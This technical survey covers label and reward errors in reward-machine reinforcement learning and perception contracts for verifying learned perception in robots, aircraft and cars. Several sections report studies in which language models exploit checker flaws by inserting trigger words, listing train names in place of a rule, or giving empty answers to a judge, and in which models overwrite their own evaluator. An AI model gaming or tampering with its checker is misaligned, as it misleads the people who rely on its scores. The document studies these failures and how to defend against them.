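A wrong label can come from four sources, and the source usually matters more than the error rate. If the policy can trigger a detector's mistake, training can make that mistake common, as with pressing on the key. Random errors usually do less harm during training.

| Source | Example | What sets the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | sensor noise produces a false *key* on 1 per cent of steps, whatever the robot is doing | the sensor |
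| Systematic error | the detector reports *key* whenever the gripper presses the key against the table | how often the robot presses it |
| Outside attack | someone deletes the label *key* on its way to the reward machine | the attacker |
| Interference by the agent | the robot knocks the camera aside, and the detector never reports *lava* again | whether the robot can reach the camera |

Most of the evidence on random and systematic errors comes from language models trained on maths and programming problems with an automatic checker. The checker's verdict, such as "the program passes its tests", serves as a proposition. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of these checkers and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors.

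### Random errors in training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The error rates for right and wrong answers then each stay the same throughout training.

Suppose a checker accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 20 per cent of right ones at random. A right answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The difference is

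J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = 0.7

While J is positive, right answers still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model improves, but more slowly. At J = 0 both earn the same on average, so the model can't learn from the reward, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B and 374 short programming problems. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and training favoured those that passed more tests than the group's average. With a fixed probability, the researchers inverted every test result for a group. *Checking the Checkers* gives the tolerable rate of inversion in this design as up to 15 per cent, and it is 20 per cent in the study's latest figures. At 20 per cent, the score on 90 other problems was within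 1 point of the 89.0 reached with correct results. At 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95 per cent interval for the 20 per cent rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

How the errors are spread also matters. Inverting 10 per cent of results group by group left the best score at 89.1, compared with 90.0 without errors. Inverting them program by program lowered it to 86.4, and test by test to 85.4, though with only two training runs each. Group errors leave 90 per cent of the comparisons intact, while if each program has its own 10 per cent chance of an error, only 43 per cent of groups of eight have no errors.

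Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which one model scored 72.0 per cent on a maths test after training with inverted rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 75.9 per cent with correct rewards. A model from another family collapsed with inverted rewards on 30 per cent of the questions.

These results are about rewards, whose errors average out over thousands of episodes. They don't carry over to the task state, where a single wrong label can spoil an episode.

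### Errors that the model can trigger

A systematic error depends on a property of the answer, so its rate changes as the model learns to produce or avoid that property. To compare the two kinds of error, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and planted a different error in the checker each time. The table shows the share of new sums that each model got right after training.

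| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

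The two planted words had such different effects because the models wrote different text around each. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of a mostly correct solution. Soon every answer earned the full reward, and the model stopped improving. A model rewarded for "python" wrote text that looked like a program and made up the program's output, so it unlearned the arithmetic.

The systematic false negatives did little harm because the models could switch to another format. Even when the checker rejected every English answer, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. A robot whose detector misses a key held by its tip could similarly learn to hold it by the middle.

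Egashira and colleagues attribute the damage from a planted phrase to how often the untrained model uses it and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. They planted two three-word phrases that both occurred in answers somewhat worse than average. The model's final score was 2 per cent with the phrase it had used in 12.8 per cent of its answers before training, and 89 per cent with the phrase it had used in 5.9 per cent. Another model, which never wrote "python", trained normally with that error in the checker.

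The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models turned out. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. The "python" error also became nearly harmless when exploiting it earned the reward only half the time, probably because right answers earned the reward every time and so became common faster.

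Planted errors show what can happen, but not how often a model finds an error in a real checker. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 500 maths problems, with a 30-billion-parameter language model as the judge. In five of ten runs, the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000, which they count as a collapse. Across these runs and ten more on easier problems, 88 per cent of the wrong answers accepted were empty. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so one clean run would have been weak evidence that the judge was sound. After they fine-tuned the judge on examples of its mistakes, no run collapsed, and the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42.

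Systematic errors do not always become more common during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing the model's real performance, and the false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. The review's evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

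### A list that passes for a rule

A checker can apply its test correctly and still accept an answer that doesn't do the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker tests whether the answer gives the correct direction for each train in the problem. A model can therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

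To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer to them. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The table shows how many of each model's answers to the 250 hardest problems passed the usual check but failed after the renaming.

| Model | Answers that passed only the usual check |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 184 |
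| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 59 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 18 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 |
| eight models without training against checkers | 0 |

The comparison between models is only suggestive, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. They got better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with each checker. For the copy trained with the usual checker, the scores under the two checks diverged after about 250 steps, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. For the copy trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

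The same idea works for detectors. Moving the camera doesn't change whether the robot holds the key, so if the label changes when the camera moves, one of the two labels must be wrong.

### Withholding labels from a trained agent

*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis (Nodari, 2023), studies an attacker who can remove labels before they reach the reward machine. The agents had already learned their tasks and, without an attack, succeeded every time.

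Two of the environments were the cookie and symbol tasks described earlier. In the third, Keys World, the agent must find two keys, open two doors and reach a goal within 500 steps. Nodari first withheld labels at random and then only those that would trigger one chosen transition of the reward machine. The table shows how often the agents failed.

| Labels withheld | Cookie | Symbol | Keys, no shaping | Keys, with shaping |
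|---|---|---|---|---|
| at random, 10% of steps | 1.5% | 0% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| at random, 50% of steps | 11.7% | 0% | 59.1% | 63.6% |
| one transition, first occurrence | 0% | 0% | 66.4% | 4.3% |
| one transition, every occurrence | 100% | 11.6% | 100% | 57.3% |

The attack that produced the 66.4 per cent failure rate removed only 0.19 per cent of labels, or about one in a 500-step episode, but did more damage than removing half of them at random. This result comes from a single agent, because the other nine trained without shaping rewards had not learned the task well enough to test. The ten agents trained with shaping used the same reward machine and failed in only 4.3 per cent of episodes. The weakness therefore seems to lie less in the reward machine than in how the policy acts when the task state falls behind the agent's actual progress.

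In the cookie task, the agent recovered from a single lost label by pressing the button again. It failed only if the attacker withheld the label every time. The symbol task has nine possible instructions, each with its own transition, so blocking one transition affects about one episode in nine.

A test with random noise can therefore badly underestimate the damage from an attack. An engineer could instead withhold the labels for each transition in turn and see whether the agent recovers. The machine in the running example is small enough to need only a few such tests. They would not cover an attacker who can add labels. Nodari tried false labels only at random, but in the running example a single well-timed false *lava* would end the task in *failed*.

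### When the agent can change its own detector

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a simple model of interference. The agent receives the reward

r = dₛ(r*)

where r* is the true reward and dₛ is a distortion that belongs to the state s. Since actions change the state, they can also change the distortion. For instance, an agent might alter its reward sensor so that it always reports 1. The same model applies to labels if L* and L̂ take the place of r* and r.

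Pressing on the key exploits a blind spot in the detector. The false label lasts only while the robot is pressing. An engineer can find the error by testing the detector on suitable images, and retraining on those images may remove it. Knocking the camera aside affects every later label that depends on it. The detector's test accuracy then no longer applies, because the engineer measured it with the camera in place, and retraining can't recover information that the camera no longer captures.

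Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. With a labelling function, an agent would do the first by changing a detector's code and the second by moving the detector's camera. They describe design principles that together remove the agent's incentive to do either.

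Language models have learned to interfere with the checker in experiments that gave them access to it. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its first attempts failed and it stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded. Eventually it interfered in 99.9 per cent of its outputs and solved only 1.2 per cent of the problems. Interference emerged most readily when honest work rarely earned a reward. In another study, only two of eight models learned to interfere without first seeing examples of it.

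The most direct protection is to put the checker out of the agent's reach. A robot's detectors and reward machine can run on a computer that the policy cannot write to, with the camera mounted beyond the arm's range. Unit tests that serve as the labelling function for a software agent should be kept where the agent can't edit them. *Checking the Checkers* reports that securing the graders of tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent without lowering the agents' task success.

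Independent measurements help when a sensor has to stay within the agent's reach. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies agents that can learn about the reward in one state while they are in another, so one corrupted sensor doesn't corrupt all the evidence. It proves that such agents can learn the true rewards if the amount of corrupt evidence is suitably limited. For example, if at most one of three cameras can be wrong about *lava*, the majority is always right. Three detectors that share one camera would not give this protection.

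Occasional independent checks may not be enough. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a correct one every tenth training step. This largely repaired the runs that had stopped improving, but the "python" runs still collapsed unless the correct checker was used every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside their correct answers.

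## Perception contracts: proving a system safe without specifying the neural network

Tests can show that a detector is usually right, but some uses need a proof, for example that a robot will never touch lava. Standard verification methods can handle the robot's movements and its controller, which follow known equations. The neural network that processes the camera images is much harder to verify. A proof about it would need a formal statement of the right output for every possible image. As Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, nobody can write that statement, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state.

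Verification tools can prove narrower facts about a network, such as that small changes to the pixels of one image barely change the network's output. This doesn't show that the original output was correct. Many published guarantees seem to rely on accurate sensing without stating it, according to *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of systems that combine software with physical machinery.

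A perception contract states the safety proof's assumption about the perception module as a map M, which gives the set of outputs the module may produce for each true state. The proof uses only M, so the network can remain a black box.

### Two conditions

Let x be the true state, e the environment (such as the lighting or weather) and o(x, e) the output of the perception module. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of M:

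1. Conformance: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state and environment under consideration.
2. Correctness: the system meets its requirement whichever output in M(x) occurs at each step.

Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. If M(x) contains every possible output, any network conforms, but the controller could receive a wildly wrong value at every step. If M(x) contains only the true value, a good controller will be correct, but no real network will conform.

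If both conditions hold in every state the system can reach, the real system meets its requirement, because M allows every run of the real system and every run that M allows meets the requirement.

This may seem circular, because the reachable states depend on the network's outputs, which the contract is supposed to describe. Li, Yang and colleagues reply that a very rough overestimate of the reachable states is enough to begin with, and that the contract can then be used to prove something much stronger. A later definition in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses induction instead. It requires conformance only inside a safe set R, and correctness means that every allowed output keeps the system in R. If the system starts in R, the network's first output conforms and the next state is also in R, so the second output conforms too, and so on.

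### A robot between two patches of lava

Suppose a robot drives along a path with lava more than 1 metre from the centre on either side. Its true offset from the centre is x metres, positive to the right, and a network estimates it as x̂. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset:

x′ = x − 0.5x̂

The contract allows an error of at most 0.1 + 0.2|x|, so the network may be less accurate further from the centre. Writing x̂ as x plus an error gives x′ = 0.5x − 0.5 × error, and therefore

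|x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.5(0.1 + 0.2|x|) = 0.6|x| + 0.05

If |x| is at most 1, then |x′| is at most 0.65, so the robot never reaches the lava. Applying the bound repeatedly from |x| = 1 gives 0.65, 0.44, 0.31 and so on, down towards 0.125, so the robot settles to within about 12.5 cm of the centre. The network could be completely wrong at an offset of 5 metres without affecting the proof, because the robot never gets there.

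The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. At x = 1, an estimate of 3 is wrong by 2 metres, but the controller responds by moving the robot to −0.5, which is safe. An estimate of −0.1 is wrong by only 1.1 metres, but the controller moves the robot to 1.05, into the lava. A contract can allow the first error and forbid the second. Astorga and colleagues define acceptable errors by what the controller does in response.

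The second result, that the robot settles near the centre, is stronger than the guarantee that it stays out of the lava. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) define contracts for results of this kind in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. The contracts use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that must keep falling, for every output that M allows, until the system is close to the target. In the example, |x| is such a function, since it falls whenever it is above 0.125. The researchers applied the method to automated landing, using simulated images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare, and found lighting and weather conditions in which the system is stable.

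### Learning a contract for lane keeping

The error bound in the example was an assumption, but for a real network, engineers have to find one from data. Astorga and colleagues did this for a simulated electric car that follows a lane using a network called LaneNet. The network estimates the car's distance from the lane's centre and the angle of its heading. The researchers collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values on three types of road, in daylight and at dawn, and divided them into 40 regions by true distance and angle.

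The safety proof relies on an invariant, a condition that must remain true at every step. Here, a combined measure of distance and angle must never increase. For each region, the method works as follows:

1. Mark each pair as safe if the controller's response to the estimate preserves the invariant.
2. Fit a decision tree that accepts all the safe pairs and rejects the others. This is the proposed contract.
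3. Ask a constraint solver for a pair that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant.
4. If there is one, add it as a negative example and return to step 2. If not, keep the contract.

The first version of the invariant was too strict. When the car is almost at the centre, a tiny error can put the network's estimate on the wrong side, and the controller then steers the car slightly away from the centre. The robot on the path has the same problem at x = 0.05, where the contract allows an estimate of −0.06, which moves the robot out to 0.08. Astorga and colleagues therefore let the measure increase as long as it stayed below a small threshold. With this change, every training pair was safe in 30 regions instead of 22.

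With the relaxed invariant and a range of speeds, the most flexible form of contract succeeded in all 40 regions. But in the other 10 regions, the contract covers only the safe pairs, and the network had already produced estimates that violate it. In some of these regions, the car is far from the centre and facing away from it. LaneNet often fails there, and the controller can then drive the car off the road. A safety proof for a whole drive would have to show that the car never enters such a region.

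On 800 new simulated drives, the contracts classified about 99.9 per cent of pairs correctly in the safe regions and 80 to 89 per cent in the unsafe ones. Rejecting an unsafe estimate also counts as correct, so these figures are not conformance rates. Rounding and approximated trigonometry sometimes led the solver to return only false counterexamples. Astorga and colleagues then accepted the contract, though they acknowledged that this is technically not a proof.

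Checking a contract can also reveal dangerous errors that cause no harm at the time. In one image, LaneNet mistook a three-lane road for a two-lane road. The car was driving slowly enough to preserve the invariant, but at a higher speed the same estimate would have broken it. The estimate therefore violated the contract, which requires estimates to be safe at every speed in the model. The check takes about 3 milliseconds, but it needs the car's true position, so it works only where other sensors can measure that.

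### Which light is good enough for landing

Li, Yang and colleagues' method also identifies the environments in which a contract can work. In one example, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 km away, using a network that finds key points on the runway in camera images. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The two environmental variables are the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun.

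Their contract is a ball of allowed estimates around a centre that depends on the true state. Ordinary regression gives the centre, and quantile regression makes the radius large enough to cover a chosen share of the samples. A program then computes every state the aircraft could reach under the contract. If any of these lie outside the boxes, the method divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes environments where the estimates are poor, and learns a new contract.

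After 12 rounds, the contract was tight enough for the proof. The method had excluded many environments with very dim or very bright ambient light. It had also excluded some with nearly normal light, because glare from the sun hid the key points. At the same sun angles, it kept some dimmer environments, because the sunlight made up for the low ambient light. A person choosing the conditions by hand might well have missed both exceptions. The result doesn't apply in the excluded conditions, so someone still has to measure the light before each landing.

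The same method worked for a simulated drone flying through a series of gates, with fog and brightness as the variables.

| | Landing | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance required | 90% | 70% |
| Conformance on the samples | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Conformance during test runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in the permitted environments | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in the excluded environments | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

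For a second set of starting positions, the method found a group of positions and environments in which the aircraft fails, and all 30 test landings from that group failed.

### Why a conformance rate is not a proof

The theorem requires every output to conform, not 92.4 per cent of them. The 30 test landings produced 30,000 estimates, of which 410 were outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a typical landing, even though the aircraft landed safely each time. The landings are good evidence in their own right, but 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

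Conformance would have to be far higher to cover a whole landing. Each landing has about 1,000 estimates, so the error rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000, as in the 1,000-step search for the key. To support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about 60,000 new samples with no violations.

Li, Yang and colleagues choose the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a measured rate can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true conformance rate p satisfies

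p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

where p̂ is the rate measured on n samples. For a gap of 1 percentage point and δ = 0.001, n is about 34,500, and they used 40,000. Strictly speaking, the inequality applies to a contract fixed before anyone draws the samples, whereas this method fits the contract to the same samples. Measuring p̂ on a new set would solve that problem.

Even a perfectly estimated rate can fall when the mix of states and environments changes, as test accuracy did in the hovering gripper example. Li, Yang and colleagues list such shifts among the limits of their method. Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can formally prove that the perception module meets its contract. The proof shows that the system is safe if the module meets the contract, but the evidence that it does is statistical.

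### From a reading back to the true state

While the robot is running, it has the network's reading but not the true state, so it can't look up M(x). An inverse contract instead maps a reading to the set of possible true values. For the robot on the path, a reading of 0.7 means the true offset is between 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the largest allowed estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and at 1 the smallest is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

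Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used an inverse perception contract to land a real quadcopter on a pad it had to find with its camera. The estimates of the pad's position were wrong mainly because the camera images lagged behind the measurements of the quadcopter's own position. A small network, trained on 5,000 measurements, turned each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad's true position. Training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position and also those that were too large, since an ellipsoid as big as the room would always contain the pad without helping to locate it.

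The quadcopter landed only if the ellipsoid fitted inside a box of 10 × 10 × 5 cm. Otherwise, it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 trials, while a version that trusted every estimate succeeded in only one. The method doesn't guarantee that a new measurement will be better than the last, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring forever.

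The ellipsoids did not contain the true position in 0.19 per cent of test measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's lag by changing one software setting, this rate rose in steps to 11.05 per cent. The network and camera stayed the same, so a seemingly minor change can invalidate a contract.

Miao and colleagues use the same idea to correct a controller that already exists. Their set of possible states is the preimage of the contract, written

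M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

for a reading y. The controller then acts as though the riskiest safe state in this set were the true one. With a reading of 0.7, the robot on the path would assume an offset of 1 and move back by 0.5 instead of 0.35. If its true offset is 1, it ends at 0.5, and if it is 0.5, it ends at the centre.

They tested this on simulated cars that keep their lane and their distance from the car in front, using three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather. With perfect perception, all 54 combinations were safe. With real perception networks, the car crashed or left its lane in the 45 combinations with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of these safe and increased the average time to finish them by only 2.8 per cent.

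The other 12 remained unsafe, and Miao and colleagues traced each failure to a true state outside the estimated preimage. They had learned the preimage from 5,000 pairs of states and readings. On test data it contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, but the theorem guarantees safety only if it always does.

The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for braking behind another car, but not always for steering. Suppose a reading could mean that the robot is at either −0.9 or 0.8 on the path. The first position is closer to the lava, so the robot would move 0.45 to the right. If it was really at 0.8, it would end up in the lava at 1.25.

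### Contracts for labels

For a labelling function, M(x) is a set of label sets, and the agent must satisfy the formula whichever of these L̂ returns at each step. Because the outputs are now label sets instead of distances, the contract has to list which wrong labels are acceptable.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) computes such lists for an aircraft that uses a network to stay on a taxiway. In the paper's simplest model, the network reports one of three positions (left, centre or right) and one of three headings, which gives nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is on the right and pointing further right, it has to turn left. Three of the nine outputs make the controller do that, so all three are acceptable, although two of them are wrong. If the aircraft is on the right but pointing straight ahead,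 six outputs are acceptable.

The method derives these lists by working backwards from the failure states, using only the controller and the aircraft's movements. It therefore gives the loosest requirement any network would have to meet. Engineers can use the lists to test a network before installing it.

The same reasoning applies to the key detector that mistakes a closed gripper beside the key for one holding it. Suppose the robot closes its gripper, goes to the locked door if the label is {key}, and tries again if it is { }.

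| True situation | Labels the detector may return | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| key in the gripper | {key} | go to the door with the key |
| gripper closed beside the key | { } or {key} | try again, or go to the door without the key |

The detector conforms to this M, but M is not correct, because {key} in the second row can leave the robot at a door it can't open. Deleting {key} from that row would make M correct, but the detector would no longer conform to it. The robot and the detector therefore have no valid contract. They would have one if the robot lifted its gripper before reading the label and the detector were always right about a lifted gripper, because the detector's mistakes at table height would no longer matter.

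Missed detections can make it impossible to prove that the robot will complete its task. Suppose the detector may also return { } when the robot holds the key. M gives no probabilities, so it allows the detector to miss the key on every attempt. The task "eventually open the door" then cannot be proved, even if the detector misses the key only one time in ten. A contract can rule out endless misses if it covers sequences of labels, for example by requiring at least one correct label in any three attempts. Păsăreanu and colleagues' full assumptions are automata that describe sequences of outputs. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a verification framework, each contract is a pair of temporal-logic formulas, one for a component's assumptions and one for its guarantees.

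When a proposition is about position, its label is uncertain only near the boundary of a region. If the robot's position estimate may be wrong by 5 cm, the label near the edge of the lava could be either { } or {lava}. *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) describes how errors in the output cause this uncertainty. A planner can allow for both labels by treating a 5 cm strip around the lava as lava too, and by moving the edges of each goal region inwards by 5 cm. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) changes the regions in this way, so that a plan that succeeds in the approximate model also succeeds in the real system. The margins can make a task impossible if the robot must pass between two patches of lava 8 cm apart, because the strips would cover the gap.

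In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* called for explicit contracts wherever a neural network passes information to symbolic software. Each contract would specify the vocabulary, units and coordinates, how long an observation remains valid, the conditions in which it is reliable, and how to treat unknown values. For the proposition *lava*, the rule for unknown values would determine in advance whether a blocked camera counts as safe.

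A contract treats a very rare label in M(x) the same as a common one, so one unlikely mistake can prevent a proof. Confusion matrices, interval models and conformal sets, such as the error bounds in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), make it possible to calculate a probability of success instead.

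## Calculating the chance that a specification holds when perception errs

An engineer who can't obtain a valid perception contract may still accept a small risk, and can calculate that risk from how often the detector makes each kind of mistake. Engineers usually record these mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the detector gives each answer in each true situation.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

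*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image. The researchers sorted the estimates into five positions and three headings and compared them with the true values on 11,108 images. The table shows the results for the heading.

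| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the model, these percentages replace the camera and the network. At each step, it draws an estimate at random from the row for the true heading, and does the same for the position. Fixed rules then determine how the controller responds and where the aircraft goes. The system is therefore a Markov chain whose size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

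Suppose the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. TaxiNet gets the position right 84.2 per cent of the time and the heading right 67.5 per cent of the time, so both estimates are right with probability 0.842 × 0.675 ≈ 0.57, and the controller goes straight. It also goes straight in another 4.5 per cent of cases because two errors cancel, usually when TaxiNet places the aircraft to the right of the line but pointing left. Otherwise the controller turns unnecessarily, to the right in 27 per cent of all cases and to the left in 12 per cent.

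After an unnecessary right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, wrong estimates make the controller turn right again about 3.7 per cent of the time, which counts as a failure in the model because the aircraft has turned too far. The chance of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1 per cent. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of such paths automatically, and took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

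Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that checks for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If the safeguard finds one, the system takes another picture, and it stops trying after a set number of failed attempts. About 82 per cent of the images passed, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 76 per cent on these and 70 per cent on all images. The safeguard reduced the calculated chance of failure.

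With a limit of ten attempts, the chance that all fail under the model is 0.179¹⁰, or about 1 in 30 million. This figure assumes that the pictures are independent, but low sun could spoil all ten.

### Errors that matter to the specification

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a general method for building such a chain. In their example, a car must stop before a crossing if there is a pedestrian on the pavement, and must not stop otherwise. The detector reports a pedestrian, another object or nothing. For a true situation x, the probability that the car moves from state s to state s′ is

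P(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), over all reports y that make the controller move from s to s′

where C(y, x) is the share of cases of x in which the detector reports y. Suppose the detector reports a real pedestrian correctly 90 per cent of the time, as another object 7 per cent of the time and as nothing 3 per cent of the time. If the controller brakes only for pedestrians, the car brakes with probability 0.90 and drives on with probability 0.10. Confusing an object with an empty pavement has no effect, because the controller does the same in both cases.

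A more sensitive detector won't necessarily make the car more likely to meet its specification. It misses fewer pedestrians, but it may also make the car stop more often for other objects, and the specification forbids those stops. Badithela and colleagues point out that designers of safety-critical systems usually try to minimise misses, but that this is not always the best way to meet formal requirements.

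Their matrix covers types of object. A matrix for a labelling function would need a row for each true label set and a column for each reported one, which makes 64 entries for the eight label sets of the running example. Measuring each detector separately would take less data but miss errors that occur together, such as when glare hides both the key and the lava.

The chain for a reward machine must also include both the true task state, which determines whether the agent has met the specification, and the estimated task state, which determines what the policy does.

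### When the error rates are uncertain

TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the chain gives this error a probability of zero. But the data are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the chance of failure, but left out transitions they had never observed. They also could not calculate the intervals beyond four steps within two hours.

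An interval Markov decision process gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker finds the values within these ranges that make failure most likely. Suppose a robot gets three looks at a patch of lava before reaching it and stops if it detects the lava once. Tests show that each look has between a 0.05 and 0.15 chance of missing the lava. If the looks are independent, the chance of missing it all three times is between 0.05³ ≈ 0.0001 and 0.15³ ≈ 0.0034.

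If misses persist, for instance because a layer of ash hides the lava at every look, the chance can be as high as 0.15. The interval doesn't cover this case, because the miss rate after a first miss is then close to 1. An engineer could add a hidden variable to the model for whether the lava is visible, but would have to measure how often the lava is hidden.

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, show how to choose intervals for a car that must brake before hitting an obstacle:

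1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the probability that the detector finds the obstacle. To be 95 per cent confident in 40 bins at once, use 99.875 per cent for each.
3. Widen the interval to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin.

The third step is needed because the second measures only an average across each bin. In one test, a simulated detector finds the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres. If a single bin covers this range, a large dataset will give a narrow interval around 0.5, which excludes the true probability at both distances. The method estimates the change across the bin from a fitted curve, here about 0.24, and widens the interval by that amount in both directions. Smaller bins need less of this widening, but each contains less data, so its confidence interval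 is wider to begin with.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the real chance of avoiding a collision lies within the calculated range, at the chosen level of confidence, if step 3 widens every interval enough. They can't guarantee this condition for a real detector, because it depends on how well the fitted curve matches the detector.

They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA, using a version of the object detector YOLO11 and a parked red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They collected 181,000 detector outputs from 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, with the car starting 50 metres from the Prius at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 runs, so 34 per cent of runs were safe.

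| Method | Did its range contain the observed safety rate? |
|---|---|
| Measured rates only | for no bin size |
| Confidence intervals without widening | only for small bins |
| Full method | for every bin size |

The results support the widening step, although a range wide enough to be right may be too wide to be useful. The data also came from only 500 approaches to one car, with about 360 outputs from each. The confidence intervals treat these outputs as independent, so they are probably narrower than they should be.

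### Prediction sets and a shield

An agent can also respond to uncertainty while it is running if its detector returns a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the right answer at a specified rate, called the coverage. For 90 per cent coverage with 99 labelled calibration images, one common version works as follows:

1. Give each image a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer. High scores mean bad predictions.
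2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new image, return every answer whose score is at most 0.8, which means every answer with a probability of at least 0.2.

If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the network's probabilities are badly calibrated, although a poor network will return large sets. The 90 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 99 images the actual figure for a given calibration set could easily be 87 or 93 per cent.

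*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, June 2025) uses such sets in a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The method first calculates, for every true state and action, the lowest achievable chance of failure over a short period after that action. The shield allows an action in a state if this chance is at most λ. When the detector returns several states, the shield allows only the actions that meet this limit in all of them.

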